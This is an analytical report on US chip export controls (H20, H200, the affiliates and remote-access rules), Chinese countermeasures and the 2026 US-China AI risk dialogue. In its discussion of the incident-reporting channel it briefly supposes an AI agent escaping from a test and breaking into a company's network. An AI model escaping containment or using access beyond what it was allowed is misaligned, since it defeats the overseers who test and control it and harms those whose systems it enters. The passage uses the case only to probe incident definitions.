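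BIS suspended the rule but never withdrew it. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs warned clients that the bureau could bring it back with a short notice, for instance if China was slow to license rare earths. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. China announced on the same day that it would keep its own suspensions until 10 January, including those covering minerals and 27 American firms on its restricted lists, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that two weeks later China extended the suspension of its gallium ban to 27 January.

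Bessent had said in September that two more months would give the governments time "to see what we can do on the economic front". They were discussing a package of tariff cuts worth $60 billion, which they had not completed when the extension came. The affiliates rule is therefore still a bargaining item, but in talks about trade.

### The H200 and the 25% payment

Washington created both the H20 restriction and the affiliates rule in 2025 and bargained them away within months. The H200, by contrast, had been under a presumption of denial since Nvidia launched it. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced on Truth Social that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. He wrote that he had told Xi, who had responded "positively!", and that 25% would go to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump OKs sale of Nvidia AI chips to China and threatens Mexico* (2025).

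In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, Chris McGuire estimated the size of the concession. The H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold three million H200s there in 2026, China would add at least three times as much domestic computing power that year as it could without them.

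The administration carried out the decision through BIS's rule of 15 January 2026 and a separate tariff. The government collects the money through the tariff, which applies to chips with the same performance thresholds when they pass through the United States, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the administration used a tariff.

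Officials named nothing that China gave in return for the approval. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Michael Horowitz, another of the Council's contributors, called the approval a "unilateral concession".

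If China had made a concession for the H200, someone would probably have mentioned it, because Bessent and Lutnick had readily publicized the earlier trades and critics were attacking the administration for getting nothing in return. An unstated exchange is still possible. The announcement came less than six weeks after Busan, while China was buying soybeans and Trump was planning a visit to Beijing, and he may have wanted to keep relations calm. Dennis Weng, a political scientist quoted by Asia Times, argued that soybean purchases put China in a position to ask for looser chip controls.

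The H200 control was the oldest and most valuable of the three, but easing it brought the smallest known return from China. Washington obtained a payment from American sellers and, at most, some goodwill from China. It obtained minerals for easing the H20 control, and minerals and a pause in the trade war for easing the affiliates rule.

### Does this make a trade for safety easier?

The published terms include no Chinese commitment on AI safety. Neither the White House nor MOFCOM listed one among the results of the Busan meeting, and no official mentioned one when explaining the H20 and H200 decisions. There is also no sign that Washington asked for one and Beijing refused, so these episodes do not show how China would respond to such a request.

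These cases show that principle does not prevent an American government from bargaining over chip controls. The truce also shows that the two governments can exchange suspensions of their restrictions with matching dates, keep the option of reimposing them, and renew the arrangement when it expires. Bessent has spoken for the administration on both the minerals trade and the AI talks, so he could connect them.

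The January rule sets another useful precedent by making a Chinese company's access to chips depend on how it behaves. Among other conditions, BIS requires exporters to describe the security measures at the Chinese buyer's data centre and to list remote users there from China and several other countries. These conditions protect American security and do not address model safety, but BIS could in principle add one about testing models before release. That would bind individual buyers without any promise from the Chinese government.

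However, the H20 and the H200 are no longer worth much as offers. Washington could withdraw permission for either and then offer to restore it, but Beijing would be making concessions to regain something it had already been given, and for chips it has since discouraged its own companies from buying. Washington could still offer Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (including the B200), high-bandwidth memory and the most advanced chipmaking tools, which are more valuable and more dangerous to give away. Horowitz expected China to ask for Blackwell next.

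A bigger problem is that China gives up little by suspending a mineral control and would give up more by making a serious safety commitment. If it suspends a control, its companies go back to selling metals they used to sell, and the government can stop them again if it is dissatisfied. Under a safety commitment, Chinese developers might have to delay a model or let outsiders examine it. Given the choice, Beijing would offer minerals. The American side might prefer that too, because compliance with trade deals is easier to measure. Bessent could express compliance with the magnet deal as a percentage, and soybean purchases can be counted, but no comparable figure exists for whether a country's laboratories are testing their models properly.

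So far, though, China has used minerals to win relief only from restrictions that Washington had just introduced. BIS suspended the affiliates rule six weeks after it took effect. The controls on high-bandwidth memory, lithography machines and chips above the H200's class stayed in place after both bargains, even though China banned gallium and germanium exports the day after BIS imposed the memory controls in December 2024. China may be unable to get these older restrictions lifted with minerals alone, in which case an American negotiator could still ask for something else.

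It is unclear whether Beijing would still make concessions on AI safety in exchange for looser controls after Washington released the H200. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, the Council's third contributor, wrote that China had learned that the United States would back down "under pressure or for expedience", and that this weakens future controls as leverage. If Beijing expects a restriction to lapse, it has good reason to wait. On balance, the three episodes have probably made a trade for safety harder to achieve, mainly because of the H200. Washington was already bargaining openly over controls when it gave up the one whose removal was most valuable to Chinese AI developers, and it did not ask for anything on AI in return.

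## What happened to the controls when the talks resumed in 2026?

Four months after BIS relaxed its rule on the H200, Trump and Xi agreed to reopen government talks on AI. By the end of November 2026, their officials had held a first session, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the presidents had met three times. Washington tightened its chip controls twice over the same period. China objected to American restrictions but kept talking, so 2026 is a second test, after 2024, of how far talks on AI risk can get while the controls stand.

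| Date in 2026 | Chip controls | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | BIS allows case-by-case review of H200 sales | |
| Mid-May | Not discussed by the leaders, according to Washington | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to start a dialogue |
| 31 May | BIS guidance on chips for Chinese companies' foreign units | |
| 20 September | | First session, in New York |
| 24–26 September | | White House summit; agreement on an incident channel |
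| 16 November | BIS releases the remote-access rule | |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and promise more cooperation |

### Beijing in May

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a notice from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, records that the two presidents held "constructive exchanges" on AI in Beijing and agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. They signed nothing on AI. According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), US trade representative Jamieson Greer said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up.

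That is only the American account, and officials below the presidents may have talked about chips. But Xi had complained to Biden about the controls at both Woodside and Lima, so his silence in Beijing would have been a change. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* suggests that Beijing wanted to prolong the trade truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls, so it may have avoided a quarrel over the existing controls. China was also making little use of the access it had. Washington had allowed each approved Chinese buyer up to 75,000 H200s, but Stan reported that Chinese customs was still blocking them in September.

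New controls came despite the calmer relationship between Washington and Beijing. On 31 May, about two weeks after the summit, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips going to Chinese companies' units abroad. According to South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*, the Commerce Department had created a possible loophole a year earlier, and such units in places like Malaysia may have been using it to get Nvidia's best chips. BIS let legitimate operators of existing data centres keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

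China retaliated that summer, though not specifically over chips. On 5 August it announced tighter export controls on drones and their key components, a security review of imported printers and copiers, and measures against six American entities. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) describes the package as a response to a series of US restrictions on Chinese companies. None of these measures involved the AI talks. Two weeks earlier, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had reported that the two governments were planning a September session, their first on AI under Trump.

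According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators predicted in July that Washington would tighten its controls further despite the talks. They argued that this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Some thought Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage in AI. On that view, China had little reason to offer concessions for looser controls, but also no reason to avoid the talks.

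### New York and Washington in September

The first session was on Sunday, 20 September, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier responsible for economic talks with the United States. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent called the talks successful and said the two sides would meet again, but gave no further details. The two sides discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026).

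A spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce said the two governments had held the AI dialogue under their "economic and trade consultation mechanism", during the eighth round of those consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The same round covered reciprocal tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce.

Four days later Xi came to the White House and said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump, who had long opposed guardrails on AI, posted the same day that he wanted to keep the technology "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In public, Xi was more willing than Trump to talk about limits, but his words committed him to very little. Stan noted that Beijing had recently dismissed an AI industry proposal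 to slow development as fearmongering.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes passages from the two governments' separate accounts of the results, and neither passage mentions chips. Both say the countries will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses the usual term. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". China later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

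The incident channel is the most concrete thing the talks have produced. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had concentrated on it in New York and that some people compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. For example, the published texts do not establish whether it would count as an incident if an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company's network. Nor do they establish how soon Washington would have to report the break-in, or whether it would have to admit that the agent was American.

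The channel would still be useful, because a government that sees an attack coming from the other country may otherwise assume it is deliberate. It doesn't require either side to slow its developers down, open its laboratories or give up any chips. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons also required little of either side, and both are weak evidence about whether China would make a more demanding promise without getting something in return.

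### AI inside the trade talks

The 2024 Geneva talks covered only AI, and nobody there had the rank to change an export rule. In 2026 Bessent and He discussed AI together with tariffs, minerals and the truce. Both were senior enough to take a bargain to their presidents, and Bessent had already taken part in two bargains over controls.

This makes linkage possible even if nobody proposes it. Suppose Bessent wants China to share its methods for testing models, and He Lifeng wants a looser chip rule. If the talks were separate, the diplomats discussing safety would have to take the chip request to another department, which would probably refuse it. In a joint negotiation, each man can grant part of the other's request in the same month without having to call it an exchange. The H20 decision may have worked this way.

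The arrangement also has a drawback for anyone who cares mainly about safety, because safety commitments compete with everything else China can offer, including the soybeans and minerals that Washington has accepted before. Trade disputes can disrupt a joint track too. If the truce collapsed, Bessent and He would have more urgent things to discuss than incident reporting, and the AI talks could lapse without either government deciding to end them. So far the damage has been limited. In August China answered American restrictions with its own, and the AI session still went ahead six weeks later.

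In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and warned that both countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. An exchange on testing would go beyond a hotline because it would involve how developers work, but it would not oblige them to hold back a model that failed.

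### The remote-access rule

Six days after the speech, BIS released the remote-access rule, which targets a practice that earlier controls had largely missed. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent one over the internet from a data centre in a third country and train its models there, without the chip entering China.

The rule restricts renting computing power only indirectly, by controlling the chips in the data centre. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, and companies whose ultimate parent is based there. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese.

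"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The hypothetical training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which takes just under six months on 10,000 H200s, would take more than six years on 760. A Chinese company could still rent enough computing power to serve a modest number of users or train a small model, but not enough to compete with the most advanced developers.

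According to Morrison Foerster, several provisions make the threshold harder to evade. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share a workload, so an operator can't get under the threshold by spreading 5,000 linked chips over ten buildings. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones. A seller can't avoid the requirement by building a controlled American chip into a foreign-made server.

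Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese-owned customers must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows its users, if the operator reports it. The exemption, summarised in EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), could matter a good deal to a company like ByteDance.

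A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will divert chips from these five countries. It makes an exception for qualifying American companies and their subsidiaries. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to show that a chip they produce for an unapproved designer is not a controlled AI chip.

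The timing probably had little to do with the AI talks. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported before the release that the department was completing the rule. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over chip sales and that its officials were preparing for a Chinese response.

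Who wrote the rule matters more to the talks. BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Bessent's department therefore helped write a new chip control while he was preparing the next stage of the AI dialogue. Bessent could hardly tell He Lifeng that another department was responsible for the controls, but his department's role would also make any offer he made to soften the rule easier to believe.

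### China's threat and the Shenzhen summit

MOFCOM responded on 17 November. Its spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls and warned that China would take unspecified countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry also said that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, the phrase it had used in September for the basis of the consultations that included AI. The ministry may have been hinting that the rule put the wider relationship at risk, but Chinese officials use the phrase constantly, and the spokesperson did not mention the AI dialogue.

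The next day Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, the first time he had done so for a foreign leader since taking power (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their talks on 19 November were friendly. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump. According to China Money Network, both their departments had helped draft the new restrictions. In its readout, China promised more cooperation on AI and drug control, and an action plan for a stable relationship. Trump appeared to distinguish between the most advanced chips, which he would keep limiting, and less advanced ones, which American companies could keep selling.

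Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials for the exchange promised for November. They may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as that exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. If so, the dialogue has consisted of one meeting of economic officials and one conversation between the presidents, and the two sides have not publicly begun comparing testing methods.

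The countermeasures do not seem to have followed either. On 24 November, a week after its threat, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse four days later. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". However, the ministry extended the suspension by only two months, compared with a year the last time, so the ban could still return soon.

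This restraint is easy to overstate, because Xi was hosting Asia-Pacific leaders that week, and cancelling on Trump three days after the rule came out would have embarrassed Xi as much as Washington. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blamed divisions inside the administration for the new restrictions and saw Trump as Xi's "best option". If they think Trump can restrain the officials behind the rule, they have good reason to stay friendly with him for now and retaliate later if he doesn't.

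### Miami and the truce deadline

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Garcia Herrero thinks China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and should "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier part of Trump's team before then. If it does, the two governments will be bargaining over chips while they are also supposed to be working out the details of the AI dialogue.

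The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. The public can comment on the remote-access rule until 19 January, China's suspension of its mineral ban lasts until 27 January, and existing data centres need licences by 17 February. Democrats are promising stricter enforcement in the new Congress, which takes office in January.

These dates give BIS room to make a concession without announcing it as one. The remote-access rule is an interim final rule, so it is in force but BIS can revise it after reading the comments. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be among the main issues that companies raise. BIS could raise the threshold in response, or grant generous licences to existing data centres, and present either as a technical adjustment. An observer would struggle to tell whether BIS was responding to the data centre industry,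 conceding in exchange for a longer truce, or making a concession for the sake of the AI talks.

### How to tell whether the controls are holding back the talks

Talks on AI risk resumed in 2026 with the main controls in place and continued after Washington tightened the controls. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that China will not discuss AI risk until the controls are lifted. It does not rule out the weaker claim that China is withholding more serious cooperation because of them. The talks produced a channel without public rules, a plan to compare testing methods and a general promise of more cooperation, and these limited results are consistent with the weaker claim.

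But they would be thin for other reasons too. In September the American president was openly reluctant to accept guardrails, and no detailed American proposal that China rejected has become public. The trade side of the consultations has also moved slowly. The new Board of Trade is meant to arrange tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but it first met only on 13 November, and the first readouts from Shenzhen gave no start date for the cuts. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two governments might start with something relatively easy, such as farm goods, to show results and build trust. Progress on AI may therefore be slow because these governments negotiate slowly with each other on most things.

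The most direct evidence that the controls matter would be a named participant or published document showing that China had refused a specific form of cooperation, such as exchanging testing methods, and had given the chip controls as its reason. That would largely settle the question. The closest available evidence is an anonymous account of the Geneva talks in The Economist, but it concerns a different US administration and different Chinese officials.

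Without such a document, the incident channel is a useful test because it is easy to set up, requiring only contact points and a definition of an incident. If the Chinese government wants the channel, it has no obvious reason to wait for more chips. If Beijing delays even this after the November rule, while trade talks continue normally, resentment over the controls would be a plausible cause. If it completes the channel but refuses to discuss testing, the reason might be chips, or it might be secrecy, since sharing test methods can reveal what a model can do.

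A change in the controls could also help show whether they affect the talks, provided little else changes at the same time. The January relaxation doesn't meet that condition, because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos before China agreed to a dialogue four months later, giving both governments a new reason to talk. A softer remote-access rule early in 2027, followed by Chinese agreement to something Beijing had earlier refused, would be more persuasive evidence of an effect. There would also be more persuasive evidence against an effect if China accepted a detailed US request on pre-release testing while Washington left every chip control unchanged.

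## What does China want eased, and what is it worth?

Chinese ministries usually object to American export controls as a whole. On 4 June 2026, after BIS had closed a loophole in its chip rules, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices" and "stop its discriminatory measures against China", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). An American negotiator could do little with such a broad demand. China's more specific wishes have emerged in private conversations, commentary and its reactions to particular rules, and some would be worth far more to Beijing than others.

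### The requests, item by item

China's most precise request on record is for relaxed controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In August 2025 Chinese officials told experts in Washington that they wanted this as part of a trade deal, according to anonymous sources in a Financial Times report summarised in The Irish Times' *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025). China argued that the controls kept its companies from making their own AI chips. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quotes one insider as saying that relaxing them would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures Huawei's processors.

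Requests for finished chips have been vaguer. Brookings' *Beyond trade*, an essay that set out Beijing's view before the May 2026 summit, said China would probably press for looser controls on semiconductors and AI, but named no particular chip. It said Beijing would probably also raise the Entity List and ask Washington to lift sanctions on more than 1,000 Chinese firms. In return, China would buy more soybeans, energy and Boeing aircraft. The essay did not list an AI safety commitment among China's possible offers.

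In October, China again demanded relief for its companies after Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products and sanctioned other Chinese firms over alleged theft of trade secrets. The Ministry of Commerce called on the United States to revoke its "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

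Beijing has publicly opposed tighter controls on chipmaking tools. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would give Japan and the Netherlands 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. China's foreign ministry criticized the bill as Trump arrived in Beijing in May, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. Rented computing power became an issue in November, when BIS released the remote-access rule. Global Times reported that China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries.

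The last demand is an end to new controls, and it may now matter more to Beijing than the others. After the May summit, the research firm Trivium China concluded in *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) that easing the existing controls was no longer a top priority, and that Chinese officials would tolerate them as long as Washington did not suddenly make them much tighter. Most of China's complaints in 2026 followed new American measures, which fits this reading. In July, for example, its top trade official told his American counterparts of Beijing's "serious concern" about the latest restrictions, according to CNA's *China expresses 'serious concern' over latest US trade restrictions* (2026). But the timing is weak evidence, because ministries mostly comment on whatever is in the news.

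### Why Beijing blocked the H200

The US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, or 100,000 according to a later Financial Times report. But Under Secretary Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

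Chinese companies wanted the chips, and by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). But in July Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could apply to buy only limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Beijing wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that each of the big internet companies received about 10,000 H200s, and that regulators wanted any beyond those to stay outside the mainland and told companies they could ship them to Hong Kong.

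This pattern looks most like protection for domestic chipmakers. Chinese chips are most usable for inference, and every company that runs its models on them brings Huawei revenue and helps it find faults in its software. Training on them is harder. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. So Beijing has let in a few American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, and large H200 imports would threaten some of that.

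The policy protects domestic chipmakers, but it leaves Chinese AI developers with scarce and expensive computing power because those chipmakers cannot meet the demand either. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but a shortage of factory capacity and memory could prevent this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

Fear of dependence leads to the same conclusion. Washington's reversals over the H20 give Chinese companies good reason to expect that they could lose the H200 too. China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it sees as unstable or insecure, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

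The Fudan researchers also mention a fear of sabotage. Requiring H200s to be tested in the United States raised Chinese concerns about tampering and about backdoors, hidden functions that could let an outsider track, spy on or disable a chip. But this fear poorly explains the block as a whole, because Beijing let some of its largest internet companies install thousands of H200s to train their models, and a compromised chip would be nearly as dangerous to those companies in Hong Kong as in Shenzhen.

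Beijing could also be holding out for better chips on better terms. The Fudan article objects to the payment that Washington takes from each sale, and rejects "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. But a government that was holding out would normally tell the other side what it wanted, and there is little sign that Beijing has. The closest thing to a sign is Trump's account of the May summit. He first told reporters that chip controls "didn't come up", then said that they did and that "something could happen on that". Chinese companies are not waiting for a better offer. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices.

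If Beijing is turning away H200s mainly out of protectionism and fear of dependence, further licences would be worth a good deal to ByteDance but very little to the Chinese government. They would therefore give an American negotiator little to trade for a safety commitment from Beijing.

### How much computing power is at stake

Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the model before the H200. One H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because the two do the same amount of arithmetic per second. The H200's advantage is its memory. Most of the figures below are Epoch AI's estimates. The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and the rental estimate comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026). Some rows give a year's production, and others give a stock of chips.

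| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| H200s, if ten buyers took 75,000 each | 750,000 |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Computing power that Chinese companies could be renting | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Huawei's output in 2028 with Chinese memory only | about 1 million |
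| Huawei's output in 2028 with ten times as much foreign memory added | about 11 million |

The smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. The 750,000 H200s would raise that total by more than a third. But they would hardly change the gap with the United States, since they equal only about 3% of what Nvidia will produce this year. Of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

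A fixed quota of chips also loses value quickly. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If Nvidia's output keeps growing at that rate, the same 750,000 H200s will equal little more than 1% of that output next year. A Chinese negotiator would therefore want a quota that rises over time, or a threshold that rises as chips improve.

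Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, and American AI developers use part of that. The estimate's upper bound of 9 million depends on how much is left for everyone else, but even the lower bound exceeds the stock of H200s in Hong Kong. Renting also suits Beijing's industrial policy, because Chinese developers can train on Nvidia chips in Malaysia while Huawei keeps its domestic customers. Relief from the remote-access rule could be worth more to Beijing than H200 licences, and Washington could withdraw it later without leaving any hardware in China.

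Easing the controls would gain Chinese developers less if they can nearly match American models with a small fraction of the chips. By October the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). But benchmarks measure how well a model answers, not how many customers a company can serve or how many experiments it can run. The price of an H200 server, at three times the usual level, suggests that Chinese companies still badly want more computing power.

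### Why memory and tools are worth more than chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but that only about 240,000 of them will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 will use a slower kind of memory, and the remaining 510,000 or so will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms smuggled in or stockpiled. Those firms bought more than 10 million stacks before the American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. That would explain why Chinese officials asked in 2025 for the controls on HBM in particular to be eased.

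Memory is a small part of an AI chip's cost, but Huawei cannot finish its better chips without it. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has about half the computing power of an H200 and uses 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To match 750,000 H200s, Huawei would need about 1.5 million of these chips, with 144 million gigabytes of memory. At Epoch AI's deliberately low price of $15 a gigabyte, the memory would cost about $2.2 billion, less than a tenth of the chips' likely selling price.

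Huawei could make many more AI chips with a steady supply of HBM. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output that year would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion, but Huawei might come closer if it could buy HBM legally. Even then, 11 million is probably too high. HBM is so scarce that Nvidia is considering using less of it in a coming product, and SMIC would have to make many more processors to go with the extra memory.

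Better chipmaking tools would address a different weakness. Epoch AI divides the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei limited to Chinese memory into two factors:

gap in output = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte of memory.

In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its output of computing power is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 Chinese memory makers should have cut Nvidia's lead in memory to a factor of 11, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte will have grown to a factor of about 9, so its output will still be roughly 100 times as large. The lead in computing power per gigabyte comes partly from finer manufacturing. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's latest chips fits about 224 million. Without advanced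 lithography machines, SMIC will probably not get past the 5-nanometre class this decade.

Looser memory controls would therefore help China soonest, while access to lithography machines would help it longest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that restricting chips protects the US lead in the short term and restricting chipmaking equipment protects it in the long term.

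Both concessions would also be worse for the United States than chip sales are. When Nvidia sells an H200 to Alibaba, an American company earns the money, the US government takes a quarter of it, and Alibaba's engineers keep working with American software. If Washington allowed HBM sales to Huawei, much of the revenue would go to the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung, and Huawei would use the memory to compete with Nvidia. Allowing sales of lithography machines would be even worse in this respect, because a factory can use them for years.

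A promise of no new controls would have a specific value to Huawei. The company lacks fine lithography and plans to compensate by stacking layers of processor circuits in its AI chips from 2030. US controls do not cover most of the machines needed to bond those layers together. Besi, a leading supplier of the machines, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. If Washington promised to leave the rules as they are, it would give up the chance to restrict these machines.

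### Safety talks as containment

Chinese analysts voiced suspicion of American motives in the 2024 talks, and state-affiliated media have done the same. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, has warned that safety talks could become an attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July Xi called for AI to stay under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Chinese ministries use almost the same phrase when they complain about chip controls. Chinese officials may see American requests to inspect models as part of the same policy as the refusal to sell chips.

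An exchange of chips for safety would not necessarily remove that suspicion. Tong Zhao has described Chinese strategists as wary of deals with a technologically stronger partner, and this exchange could give them good reason to be. China's developers would accept limits on their work, while BIS could block chip exports again with a rule that took effect the day it was published. Beijing would also rely more on American hardware, which it has spent 2026 trying to avoid.

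Chinese experts writing publicly about the dialogue do not generally ask for chips first. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises several of their articles from around the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wanted narrow projects on shared risks, such as technical exchanges on testing and a channel for AI incidents. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the two governments to build on their 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, set conditions that cooperation be reciprocal, stick to high-risk subjects and leave room for developing countries, and said China would not submit to frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". In the newsletter's summary, none of the three made looser chip controls a condition.

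Cai's condition of reciprocity could be harder for Washington to meet than it sounds. If American officials want to see how DeepSeek tests its models, Chinese officials will expect to see how OpenAI tests its own. Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, gave a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on concessions. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," he told an audience at the US Capitol in April, according to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*.

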